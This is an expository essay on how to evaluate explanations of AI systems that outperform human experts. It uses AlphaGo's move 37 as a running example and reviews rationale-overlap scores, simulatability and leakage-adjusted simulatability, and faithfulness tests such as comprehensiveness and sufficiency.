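# Evaluating explanations of AI systems that outperform human experts

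## Systems that outperform experts, and what there is to explain

Some AI systems now play games, diagnose or predict better than the best people at the same task. Researchers try to explain why these systems produce particular outputs. When a system is no better than an expert, the expert can judge whether an explanation is right. Once the system is better, the expert's judgment is much weaker evidence, because a disagreement may mean that the explanation is bad or that the expert has missed something.

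The best-known case comes from Go, a board game in which two players place black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid and compete to surround territory. On 10 March 2016 (Google, *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, 2016), AlphaGo, a program built by the Google-owned company DeepMind, played the second game of a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who held 18 world titles. On move 37, AlphaGo placed a black stone on the fifth line from the right-hand edge. Players usually settle the corners and sides first (more than half the points lie within three lines of an edge), and a stone that far in seems to give the opponent the area between it and the edge.

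*Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016), a blog post from the following day, describes how people reacted to the move. The professional commentator Michael Redmond thought someone had transmitted it incorrectly. The post's writer at first thought it was a beginner's move. Lee left his chair with his clock running, spent more than 15 of his remaining 95 minutes on a reply, and went on to lose the game to AlphaGo.

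Suppose someone had explained the move that afternoon by saying that the stone gives up part of the side in return for influence over the centre. The explanation is plausible, but nobody in Seoul could have checked it, because the move had just broken the principles a professional would have used to judge it. The win did not settle whether the explanation was right either, since the game lasted 211 moves and expert commentary had Lee ahead for several stretches after move 37. AlphaGo's own evaluation reportedly showed a steady advantage in the closing phase, but using it to check the explanation would be circular. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* raises the question of who, besides AlphaGo, could verify the human commentators.

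AlphaGo itself produced a move and some numbers, but no reason for the move. In rough outline, a policy network, which DeepMind first trained on a large collection of human games, gives each legal move a starting probability. A value network estimates from the whole board who will win. A search then plays out continuations and shifts its effort towards the moves that keep leading to good estimates. Google puts the chance that a human would have played move 37 at 1 in 10,000, and the search chose it anyway. That number measures how unusual the move was, and a blunder can be just as unusual. Google gives the same odds for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which led to AlphaGo's only loss of the match.

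AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) later analysed the game with KataGo, a separately built Go program. KataGo would have made one exchange of stones first and then played the same move. This is decent evidence that the move was good, but two programs can select the same move through different computations, so the explanation about the centre is no better supported than it was in 2016.

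### Superhuman at what, and why

A superhuman system is one that outperforms leading human experts on a defined task. In chess the usual yardstick is the Elo rating, which turns results into a number. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

with a win counting 1 and a draw one half. A lead of 400 points means about 0.91 points a game. This is an average over many games, so it gives no verdict on a single move, and a system with a large lead can still go badly wrong in a particular position. Lee's win in game four is an instance.

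Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, name three possible sources of AI systems' superiority over human experts: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning over knowledge that people already have, and knowledge that people lack. (AlphaZero is AlphaGo's successor, which learned chess by playing against itself.) The researchers set the first aside and treat the other two together as superhuman knowledge.

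The difference affects what an explanation can contain. If a machine wins because it examines vastly more continuations, an accurate explanation of a move is a long list of variations, from which a person can learn little. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is fairly close to this case. Computation alone is a less likely explanation for AlphaGo's success, because Go programs that relied mainly on exact calculation had stayed far below professional strength for years. But AlphaGo also searched, and nobody can tell from a move alone how much of it came from search.

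### Human knowledge and machine knowledge

Schut and colleagues use two overlapping circles to show what humans and machines know and can do. The human circle, H, contains people's concepts, knowledge, and the capabilities that these make possible, and M contains the machine's. The overlap, M∩H, is what both have, and H minus M is what only people have. M minus H is machine-unique knowledge, meaning useful information that a model represents and people do not yet have.

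There is good evidence for the overlap. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from the program's internal activations (the numbers a network computes between input and output), even though it had never seen a human game. So a machine can arrive at human ideas without copying them. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different chess model of grandmaster strength. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper ones, which they describe as drifting towards alien representations. They may be right, but failing to detect human concepts doesn't establish that the model has new ones, because the deeper layers might hold the same concepts in a form that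 the detector misses.

Schut and colleagues give Move 37 as an example of M minus H, which is a slightly generous interpretation. Lee's and Redmond's surprise shows that the move lay outside professional habit, but not that it came from knowledge someone could state and reuse, rather than from a calculation that happened to work out in one position. Schut and colleagues themselves require more than surprise. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for a task, with the irrelevant parts stripped out. They test usefulness by teaching the concept to another player, and their students included chess grandmasters.

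H also changes over time. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017), DeepMind's own account, describes an early invasion of the corner that Go textbooks had long disparaged because it gives the opponent too much influence. AlphaGo played it without the usual follow-up exchanges, and at least one professional soon tried the new version in an official game. Kim Jiseok, one of Korea's top players, took up another of the program's opening lines and won with it, though one win is thin evidence that the line is good. An expert who graded a reason for playing either line against the textbooks of 2015 would have marked it wrong, but might have marked the same reason right two years later.

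Baker and Fan also show how easily people can explain a move after the fact. In one game AlphaGo placed six stones along the second line from the edge, where, according to a Go saying, there is only defeat. Their explanation is that the stones keep White's groups apart. Fan Hui is a strong judge of the game. According to Google DeepMind, he was a three-time European champion and had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo in October 2015. But the explanation is a human reading of the board, and Baker and Fan report no test of whether anything inside AlphaGo corresponds to it.

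*Position* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that humans and machines have differing concepts, and argues that people will need new words for some of the machine's. If this is right, an explanation in ordinary vocabulary will tend to recast whatever is in M minus H as something humans and machines already share. Schut and colleagues make much the same criticism of interpretability research, which studies the insides of AI models.

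### Where the right answers come from

The scope for machine-unique knowledge depends on where a task's correct answers come from. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2021) adopts a distinction between emulation and discovery tasks from earlier work by Lai and colleagues. In an emulation task, human judgement sets the correct answers and the model learns to copy it. For example, researchers pay people to label thousands of sentence pairs according to whether one sentence follows from the other. In a discovery task, such as predicting whether a medical treatment will work, a process outside human judgement determines the answers, so a model can pick up patterns that people have missed.

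On a pure emulation task, a system can be superhuman only in speed or consistency, because any answer that differs from the human one counts as an error by definition, even if it has merit.

Most real tasks fall between the two ends. A model that learns from radiologists' readings of scans is copying radiologists. If it learns from biopsy results instead, the task moves towards discovery, though a pathologist still has to examine the biopsy. AlphaGo's training covered most of the range. It began by imitating human games, then improved by playing for wins, which the rules of Go decide. AlphaZero learned entirely by playing for wins, without imitating human games.

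### The forms an explanation can take

Researchers use "explanation" broadly to mean any account of why a model gives an output. The main forms look very different.

A saliency map is a heat map over the input, brighter where the input had more effect on the output. Saliency maps suit photographs better than board games, because a square either holds a piece or does not, and Schut and colleagues note that these maps generally need inputs that vary continuously. They also show only which parts of the input mattered. Tan similarly notes that when people highlight words in a text, the highlights do not show how the evidence leads to the answer.

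To find a concept vector, researchers take a network's internal activations at some layer, a list of numbers z, and look for a direction v such that the product v·z is high when a concept is present and low when it is absent. Been Kim, one of Schut's co-authors, explained in an interview with Quanta Magazine (2019) that this lets researchers explain a model using concepts that matter to its users. A doctor diagnosing cancer cares about things like the patient's age or past chemotherapy, but earlier methods could explain a model only in terms of its input features, such as single pixels.

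A counterfactual image is a copy of the input edited just enough to change the model's output. If a model classifies a scan as diseased, the counterfactual is a similar scan that it classifies as healthy, and the difference between the two is the explanation.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to reconstruct the first network's activations by combining only a few parts at a time from a large learned dictionary. Each part is called a feature. Someone then names each feature after looking at the inputs that activate it, so the name is a human guess about what the feature represents.

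A symbolic formula replaces the model, or part of it, with an equation short enough to read. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, describe two ways of finding one. Genetic programming builds candidate formulas from simple operations such as addition and multiplication, and researchers then pick from those that trade off accuracy against length. Sparse regression starts from a fixed library of candidate terms and keeps the fewest that fit the data. A short formula may fit less closely than the network it came from, but Vinuesa and colleagues would accept that if the formula exposes a mechanism that holds more widely.

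Last, a language model can write out its own reasons in text, which is the easiest form of explanation to read and possibly the easiest to over-trust. Vinuesa and colleagues warn that after-the-fact justifications, especially ones that resemble human reasoning, can create a false sense of understanding, and they say the same of heat maps.

### Where systems exceed experts, as of October 2026

Games have the clearest record because results are public and anyone can count them. Chess programs have been ahead of the best humans since around the time of Deep Blue. In Go, AlphaGo beat Lee 4–1 in March 2016 and Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 in May 2017. Google DeepMind's own assessment is that the win over Lee came a decade ahead of its time, but *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, which came from outside the AlphaGo project, had also predicted that human players would stay ahead until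 at least 2030.

Outside games there is no equivalent of the Elo rating, and claims that a system outperforms experts are less precise. In January 2026, Vinuesa and colleagues wrote that deep networks often match or surpass human experts in tasks from protein folding to the control of turbulent flow. They were surveying other people's results, and "match or surpass" covers two different situations.

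Some medical imaging models do a radiologist's ordinary work, so it makes sense to compare them with radiologists. Others do something no clinician does, such as identifying a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. Outperforming doctors at such a task is not a demanding test, since doctors are not trained for it, but it strongly suggests that the image contains information people had not noticed.

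In mathematics, many of the boldest claims about AI systems come from the companies that build them. This matters less than it would in medicine, at least when a result has a complete proof, because a mathematician or a proof-checking program can check the steps without trusting the company. But someone can check every step without understanding why the proof works.

### Five questions to ask of an explanation

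At least five questions apply to the earlier explanation of move 37, that the stone gives up part of the side for influence over the centre. Answering yes to one question does not imply a yes to the next.

A commentator's explanation that AlphaGo chose a move for its influence over the centre may not be true of the model. Perhaps nothing in AlphaGo tracks that influence and the search found the move some other way, in which case the explanation describes the commentator's thinking rather than the program's computation.

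The idea could be false even if the program represented it. We can test the idea by checking whether trades of this kind win games against strong opponents.

The explanation doesn't seem new when worded in terms of influence, because Go players were talking about influence long before AlphaGo. If anything is new, it is probably how much side territory the influence is worth, and the explanation includes no figure for that.

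If people can learn the idea, a player who has studied it should do better in positions they have never seen, not just be able to repeat it.

KataGo's agreement is a partial check on the move that does not rely on AlphaGo's authority. To check the reason given for the move independently, someone would have to turn "influence over the centre" into a prediction that could fail, and then play out the positions.

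## Why agreement with human reasoning fails as a test

The quickest way to check the explanation of move 37 would be to ask strong professionals why they might play there and see whether they give the same reason. Researchers who work on language systems have turned this kind of comparison into a score. The score takes little computation, but an accurate explanation can score badly when the system uses a pattern that experts have missed.

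### Scoring the overlap with experts

Rationale overlap measures how closely the evidence an explanation marks matches the evidence people marked. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collects seven text datasets in which people highlighted the words or sentences that support the correct answer. The researchers compare these highlights with the words an explanation method highlights.

They do this in two ways. Intersection over union divides the number of words that both sides marked by the number that at least one side marked, and a highlighted passage counts as a match if the ratio is above 0.5. Token F1 (a token is a word or part of a word) combines precision, the share of the explanation's words that people also marked, with recall, the share of people's words that the explanation also marked:

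F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose experts mark five words in a hotel review as signs that the review is fake. An explanation of a fake-review detector marks four words, including one of the experts' five. The two sets share one of the eight words marked in total, so intersection over union is 1/8, or 0.125, which is too low to count as a match. Precision is 1/4, recall is 1/5, and F1 is 0.22. When DeYoung and colleagues scored human annotators against a majority vote or an existing annotation, the average F1 ranged from 0.62 to 0.87 depending on the dataset, so 0.22 looks like a clear failure.

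The explanation's other three words might be noise, or they might help to separate fake reviews from genuine ones in a way the experts had never noticed. F1 is 0.22 in either case.

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) discusses a detector for which the word "Chicago" was an important sign of a fake review. The paper gives two reasons. Paid writers had invented the dataset's fake reviews, which were about hotels in Chicago, and people who make up a stay tend to leave out specifics such as the street or neighbourhood. The first reason is a quirk of the data, while the second might hold for other cities. Few experts would have highlighted "Chicago", so including it would lower an explanation's overlap with their reasoning, whichever reason mattered more.

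A program could also get a perfect score without looking at the model. If it learned to predict exactly which words experts highlight, its F1 would be 1 for any detector. DeYoung and colleagues acknowledge that overlap measures plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people. They add separate tests of faithfulness that remove the highlighted words or keep only those.

Even where experts are right, their highlights may be incomplete. Annotators often stop once they have marked enough evidence to support the answer, so an explanation that includes a second, equally good passage loses precision. DeYoung and colleagues paid for complete annotations on some of the datasets to reduce this problem. Medical doctors annotated one dataset, about the results of clinical trials. The researchers expected the doctors to agree with one another but did not have two of them annotate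 the same document, so nobody knows how high an expert would score on that dataset.

Free-text explanations raise the same difficulty. Researchers have often scored them with BLEU, which counts the phrases a text shares with a human-written reference. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, describe a case in which the human answer is A and the model's output is B. An explanation that argues for A will score higher than one that argues for B, although it can't be the reason the model chose B. If the model is right and the human is wrong, BLEU gives the higher score to an argument for the wrong answer. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, add that a case can have many valid explanations, so comparing with one of them is a poor measure even if that one is correct.

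### Why people's reasons are a weak reference

All of these scores treat people's reasons as correct. Tan gives several grounds for doubting this. On a discovery task, people may have the wrong answer, and their reasons would then support it. Tan mentions a dataset in which people explain their actions in a game, where they may often have missed better actions.

People can give the right answer without being able to explain it. Most drivers can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can explain in detail why it does. People also misreport how they reached a judgement. Tan cites a 1977 paper by Nisbett and Wilson on how inaccurate such reports can be, and later research on admissions decisions, where people can use legitimate information to justify a preference based on race.

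Tan's most damaging observation is that people can still give reasons when their label is wrong. If they can do this about as easily as when the label is right, then having a reason is weak evidence that the label is correct.

The reasons people give also depend on what the researchers asked for. Tan compares two projects on the sentiment of reviews. One told annotators to highlight the most important words that would tell someone to see the film, and the other asked for all words that reflect the sentiment. These instructions will probably produce different highlights, so the same explanation of the same model could get a different score against each set.

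Tan argues from psychology and examples, and does not count how often experts' explanations are wrong. Many of the datasets come from online workers rather than specialists, and an experienced radiologist might well do better. But face recognition shows that careless annotation isn't the only problem. In *Four Principles of Explainable AI as Applied to Biometrics*, a paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Phillips and Przybocki (2020) cite research showing that people do not know which facial features matter most when they recognise someone. Nearly everyone recognises faces well, so people have this skill without being able to describe it.

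In a case study of AI that is superior to humans, Phillips and Przybocki discuss explanations that do not fit a person's experience. This mismatch can happen because people understand their own decisions poorly. It can also happen because the system is better at the task, as some face recognition algorithms are when compared with most people. A system may also find solutions outside the usual paths of human reasoning, and people might then need time to understand even a good explanation. Some systems also work at a scale no person can match, such as searching millions of faces instead of comparing two.

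In each of these situations, a mismatch with intuition is expected, and a match doesn't show that the explanation is accurate. In one of their examples, a system explains that an object is a car because it is the right size and has four wheels. This explanation is plausible, but the system actually classified the object as a car because it resembled a car in the training data.

They propose specially training a group of people, with their own tools, to understand such systems and explain them to everyone else. That may help users, but it doesn't provide a test, because the group still needs a way to check whether its own understanding is correct.

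### Grading against published research

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) compared an AI agent's explanations of what happens inside language models with explanations that researchers had carefully investigated and published. They built the agent on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.1 and, for each of six tasks, gave it a list of the components that a smaller model uses. In one task, a sentence introduces two people and says that one of them gave something away, and the smaller model has to supply the name of the other. The agent ran experiments and described what each component does. A second model, GPT-5, then tried to match each description to one in the published research.

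By this measure the agent looked competitive with human researchers, but some of the disagreements came from problems with the human reference analyses. One published analysis had described a particular attention head (a component that picks out which earlier words to draw information from) as a "previous-token head", which looks at the word just before. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 other texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The published label is partly right, but the agent's disagreement with it wasn't clearly an error.

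Some of the agreement may also have come from memory. When the researchers asked Claude about the task with the two names without letting it run experiments, it could list the components and their published roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering them. To test how much the agent relied on memory, the researchers mixed scrambled data into its experimental results. Its accuracy fell substantially once scrambled data made up more than 70% of the mix, so memory can't explain all of its accuracy. With less scrambled data, accuracy barely changed, which might mean that the agent remembered the answer or that it could still make out the pattern.

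One alternative to using published explanations is to exchange parts of two attention heads and measure how much the model's predictions change. If the heads do the same job, the predictions should barely change. A grouping of heads gets a high score if heads in the same group are more interchangeable than heads in different groups.

On this test, the researchers' published groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21 across five tasks, while random groupings scored between −0.18 and −0.28, so the published groupings contain real information. On the acronym-completion task, however, the agent's best grouping scored 0.30 and the published one 0.16. That was the best of fifteen attempts, and the average attempt was far worse, so it is weak evidence that the agent had found a better explanation. Still, this test allows an agent to outscore the published grouping. If the agent had been scored on agreement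 with that grouping, any difference could only have lowered its score.

### Predicting the model instead of agreeing with it

Simulatability takes a different approach. Instead of comparing an explanation with what people would have said, researchers test how well someone who has the explanation can predict the model's outputs. Wiegreffe and colleagues measure the benefit of an explanation as

gain = accuracy with the input and the explanation − accuracy with the input alone.

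If an observer predicts 55 of 100 outputs correctly from the inputs alone and 75 with explanations as well, the gain in accuracy is 0.20. The observer predicts what the model does, including when it is wrong, so nobody has to decide whether the model's answer or the expert's is better. This makes simulatability much more suitable than overlap with human reasoning for evaluating explanations of a superhuman system.

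An explanation can help people predict a model's output just by giving the output away. In one of Hase and colleagues' examples, a question asks what marathon runners might be prone to if they push themselves too hard, and one possible answer is "exhaustion". The model's explanation is that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted. Anyone who reads this can predict the output, but they have learned almost nothing about how the model works. Human-written explanations often leak the answer too. Hase and colleagues estimate that they do so about 85% of the time in one dataset of commonsense questions and 97% of the time in a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. They don't regard a leak as a fault in itself, but want to separate it from the rest of what an explanation contains.

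To do this, they first check whether an observer can predict the output from the explanation alone, without the input. If so, the case counts as leaking. They then work out the average gain separately for leaking and non-leaking cases, and take the mean of the two:

LAS = ½ × (gain on leaking cases + gain on non-leaking cases).

Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) measures how much explanations improve an observer's predictions of a model's output. It computes the gain separately for cases where the explanation gives away, or leaks, the output and cases where it doesn't, then averages the two gains with equal weight. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak. With the explanations, the observer's accuracy rises from 60% to 100% on those 90 cases and stays at 50% on the other 10. The average gain over all 100 cases is 0.36, all of it from leaks, but LAS is ½ × (0.40 + 0), or 0.20.

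The adjustment reduces the reward for leaking but does not remove it. On a leaking case, the observer can get the output from the explanation, so the gain mostly reflects how often they would have been wrong without the explanation. The 10 non-leaking cases also determine half of the score, and at a leakage rate of 97%, only three cases in every hundred would do so. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) raises a similar objection, that frequent leakage may overwhelm the averaging. It would be safer to report the gain on non-leaking cases by itself, along with the number of those cases.

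LAS can at least show that a human-written explanation is bad. The correct answer to a question about when people buy more products was "economic boom", but the human explanation was "being able to use", which exactly matched one of the wrong options. Observers predicted the model's output correctly without this explanation and incorrectly with it, so the case scored −1. If explanations were scored by their overlap with human ones, this text would have been the reference they had to match.

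It matters whether observers in a study are predicting the model's output or the correct answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues switched from the first to the second in their experiments because the noise they added to the inputs often made the model's outputs unusable. By that measure, human-written explanations raised accuracy by about 8 points on the sentence-pair task and by 19 to 21 points on commonsense questions, whereas explanations from a model that produced its answer and explanation together lowered it by about 1 and 6 points respectively. This is a reasonable way to test whether an explanation supports the correct answer. But people decide what the correct answer is on tasks like these, so the test again depends on agreement with people.

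### Language models as observers

Human observers are expensive, so many researchers now use language models instead. Hase and colleagues used a small language model and compared it with human observers in two experiments. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that language models used as observers can get high scores while making little use of the explanations.

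Poché and colleagues studied models that classify text, for example by the occupation of the person in a biography, the topic of a news story or the emotion in a comment. A language model acting as the observer received a description of the task and, depending on the condition, some examples with the classifier's outputs, and explanations in the form of concepts, highlighted words or written reasons. It then had to predict the classifier's outputs on new texts without explanations. The study used four observers from different developers, all with at most 15 billion parameters.

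The new texts were chosen so that the classifier was right on half of them and wrong on the rest. An observer that ignored the classifier and always gave the correct answer would therefore score 0.5. Given only the task description and class names, observers scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Scoring that high requires matching at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without seeing any of its outputs. The same ambiguous texts probably mislead both models.

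This left little for the explanations to add. They slightly improved the results of three of the four observers and worsened those of the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B. Sometimes the quality of the explanation made no difference to the score. In a set of biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method's concept for "dentist" consisted of words like "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor", and counted against that class. Another method's concept consisted of words like "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". Both methods had an average score of 0.712. Explicitly telling the observer to imitate the classifier generally worsened its score.

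An earlier protocol replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0" to stop observers from solving the task themselves. Poché and colleagues tested this protocol with an explanation whose concept for each class was just the class name, such as "surgeon" for "Class_0". This explanation contained no information about how the classifier works, but it beat every real explanation method because it revealed what the labels meant.

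Poché and colleagues do not claim that the observers ignored the explanations completely. The observers were also small by the standards of 2026 and did not reason before answering, so larger models might behave differently. The clearest improvements came on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the observers did worse on their own. This is mildly encouraging for superhuman systems, since an observer that can't solve the task has more reason to use the explanation. But this does not solve the problem of leakage. Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the model's errors, using tasks that the observer can't solve from prior knowledge, and always comparing real explanations with one that only leaks the answer.

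### When people have no intuitions about the task

Someone who can predict a model's output may still not know when to believe it. Chen and colleagues distinguish three things a person might understand about a case: the correct answer, the model's output, and whether the two differ. They call the rule that determines the correct answer the task decision boundary, and the rule that determines the output the model decision boundary. The difference between these boundaries is the model's error.

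Chen and colleagues draw causal diagrams, in which arrows show what influences what. Almost all explanation methods work from the model alone, so the diagrams have an arrow to the explanation from the model but none from the correct answer. If a person can't see the model's output, the explanation can help them predict it, which is why simulatability works. If they can already see the output, the explanation gives them no further information about whether it is correct, because anything the explanation contains about the correct answer came through the model, and Chen and colleagues assume that the output is already the model's best guess.

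People need some knowledge of their own to judge whether a model's associations are right. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who knows no human language and has to sort articles by topic. If an explanation highlights the word "basketball" in an article that the model classifies as sport, the alien can learn that the model associates the word with sport. But it can't judge whether that association is right because, unlike a person who knows what basketball is, it sees only a meaningless string.

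When a superhuman system relies on a pattern that overlaps with what experts know, they can spot an irrelevant feature or a relationship that runs in the wrong direction. Outside that overlap, their approval or disapproval is weak evidence of whether the output is correct, even if the explanation describes the model perfectly.

The result depends on its assumptions. If a model reports 51% confidence on one case and 99% on another, its user learns something about likely errors that the outputs alone don't contain. The proof also covers one case at a time, and leaves open whether someone could learn a new pattern from many explanations. Chen and colleagues suggest getting around the result by adding information about the model's errors to the explanation, for instance that the model is 90% accurate when "Chicago" is an important feature. That figure has to come from comparing the model's outputs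 with correct answers.

Their experiment tested how intuition affects what people accept. They asked 242 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and showed them an output and the feature that supposedly mattered most. One group saw the feature names, age and education, while the other saw only "feature A" and "feature B". The researchers made up the outputs and explanations to control whether these fitted common intuitions.

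People who saw the real feature names agreed with the output 54% of the time. Someone who followed common intuitions and ignored the model would have agreed half the time, so these people were deciding almost independently of the model. Without the names, people had nothing to judge the output by and tended to accept it, so agreement rose to 71%.

The researchers also compared cases with the same output but different explanations. Among the 70 participants who believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both, 91% agreed when the explanation fitted those beliefs and 84% when it didn't. The difference is modest, but only the explanation could have caused it, and the explanations were invented. Chen and colleagues say the experiment supports their theory but doesn't directly test the theorems.

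It is hard to evaluate explanations by whether they help people make better decisions. In *Harnessing Explanations to Bridge AI and Humans*, Lai, Carton and Tan (2020) knew of no experiment in which explanations had significantly improved people's accuracy, except by making them trust a model more accurate than they were. Newer experiments may have found otherwise, but better judgment becomes harder to distinguish from greater trust as systems improve. If a system is right 90% of the time and its users 70%, anything that persuades them to defer to it more often will tend to improve their accuracy, and a false explanation could do this as well as a true one.

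### Where familiar concepts are still the right standard

A good reason to ask that explanations use concepts experts already have is that someone often has to act on the explanations. Orgad, Barez and colleagues argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) that we should judge research on the insides of models by the decisions it makes possible. One of their examples is a radiologist, who needs clinically relevant features rather than pixels, like the cancer doctor in Been Kim's example. Even a real feature is hard to use in deciding on treatment if the radiologist can't name it or find it on a scan.

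*The FIX Benchmark* (Jin, Havaldar and colleagues, 2024) measures this kind of fit directly. FIX stands for "features interpretable to experts". Explanation methods often assume that meaningful features are already available, but an image or a long series of measurements comes as thousands of separate numbers, and even experts struggle to define mathematically which groups of them matter. Jin and colleagues worked with specialists in cosmology, psychology and medicine to score how well groups of features match expert knowledge, and found that popular methods score poorly. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) covers text explanations, and its co-authors come from departments including surgery, cardiovascular medicine and astronomy.

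A low score on such a benchmark is useful to a hospital that wants explanations its doctors can read. But the score alone does not show whether the features are meaningless or real but unfamiliar.

Rationale overlap is a mostly sound test on emulation tasks, where the model is meant to reproduce human judgments. If the task is to decide whether people would say a document supports a claim, the sentences people point to are good evidence of what should count toward the answer. A low overlap score then suggests that the explanation is bad or that the model is using something it shouldn't. Overlap can't distinguish between these, because a model can give the same answers as people for different reasons.

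### What remains useful in simulatability

For superhuman systems, the main test worth keeping is whether people given the explanation predict the model's output better than people without it. The test is most informative when the model departs from what experts would do, since experts can predict the other cases unaided.

For move 37, this would mean finding new positions in which AlphaGo's choice surprises professionals. Players would guess the program's move, some after reading an explanation about trading side territory for central influence and others after reading an irrelevant text of the same length. The explanation would have to avoid naming the move or indicating its area of the board. A similar procedure can test whether people have learned a machine's concept, by asking them to recognise it in examples they haven't seen.

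If the explanation helped players predict AlphaGo's moves, it would contain some information about AlphaGo's choice of moves. If it didn't help, the result would be harder to interpret, because players might understand the idea and still be unable to calculate which move achieves it. Even a large improvement in prediction wouldn't show how the program arrives at its choices, because a rule such as "it often plays on the fifth line in open positions" might help players predict its moves without corresponding to anything in its computation.

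## Testing whether an explanation describes the model

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produces the model's output. An explanation can be faithful even if an expert finds it strange or the output it explains is wrong.

Researchers can test faithfulness on systems that outperform every expert because they check the explanation against the model's own behaviour, which doesn't require knowing the best move or diagnosis. They change something, run the model again, and compare the result with what should happen if the explanation is accurate. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes what the model does from what a human would do with the same input.

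Someone still has to decide what to change and what counts as a match. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues that the definition of faithfulness leaves these choices open, and shows that reasonable tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. When a US lender refuses someone a loan, it has to list its principal reasons, and the choice of test partly determines which list passes as accurate.

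### Removing or keeping the marked evidence

The most common tests remove the evidence that an explanation marks, or keep only that evidence. DeYoung and colleagues define two scores for this:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

Here x is the full input, R is the marked evidence, and s is the probability the model gives to the class it originally predicted. Good evidence has high comprehensiveness, meaning the prediction depended on it, and low sufficiency, meaning it was nearly enough by itself to produce the prediction.

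Suppose a model gives a hotel review a 0.90 probability of being fake, and an explanation marks four words. Without those words the probability falls to 0.40, and with only those words it is 0.85. Comprehensiveness is 0.50 (0.90 − 0.40) and sufficiency is 0.05 (0.90 − 0.85), both good scores.

Suppose another explanation marks four different words. The probability falls to 0.20 without them and is 0.60 with them alone, so comprehensiveness is 0.70 and sufficiency is 0.30. This explanation is better on comprehensiveness and worse on sufficiency, and the formulas don't determine which one is more faithful.

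Shanklin and colleagues prove that both scores can also disagree with a third, called infidelity. It applies to explanations that give every feature an importance score. If φ is the list of scores and I is a change to the input, the explanation predicts that the output will change by φ·I. Infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction:

infidelity = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])².

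Length also affects the scores. An explanation that marks the whole input has a perfect sufficiency of 0, so only explanations of similar length can be compared fairly. DeYoung and colleagues' simplest solution was to keep as many words as people had highlighted on average in each dataset. This makes the test depend on human judgment, which is a problem for a superhuman system because the model may rely on far more evidence than a person would. Their alternative avoids this by removing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and averaging the results. *Noiser* (2025) uses a softer version that randomly masks parts of each word's internal representation in proportion to the word's importance score, instead of treating all marked words alike.

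DeYoung and colleagues found, using film reviews, that an explanation's faithfulness to the model can differ widely from its agreement with people. They compared attention weights (which determine how much a network draws on each word), gradients (how much the output responds to a small change in each word) and LIME (which perturbs the input many times and fits a simple model to the outputs).

| Method | Agreement with human highlights | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
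|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

LIME did best on both faithfulness scores, although it agreed with people barely more than random scores did. Anyone choosing a method by human agreement would have picked attention. But LIME has an advantage on the faithfulness scores because it builds its explanations by perturbing inputs and observing the outputs, which is close to what the test measures.

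### Unnatural inputs and redundant evidence

Deleting the most important words from a text often leaves something no one would write. The problem is worse in Go, where removing six stones can leave a position that no sensible game would reach. If AlphaGo's evaluation then changed, the missing stones might have mattered, or the program might just be unreliable on such positions.

*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) makes this objection to image tests that delete pixels, blur them or replace them with an average colour. It proposes inpainting, which fills the gap with realistic content, and filters out edits that turn the image into something unrelated. This is probably an improvement, but inpainting has a weakness when the evidence is a pattern people haven't noticed, because the inpainting model might have learned the same pattern and paint it back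 in without anyone who looks at the picture knowing.

Another option is to remove the features from the training data and retrain the model. The new model has been trained on inputs with gaps, but it is a different model and may have learned to rely on other features.

The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that removal tests and retraining tests rank explanation methods differently. It also reports that Fake-CAM, an obviously wrong heat map that Poppi and colleagues built, can outscore leading methods on existing tests. A good score on one of these tests is therefore weak evidence that an explanation describes the model, unless obviously wrong explanations score badly on that test.

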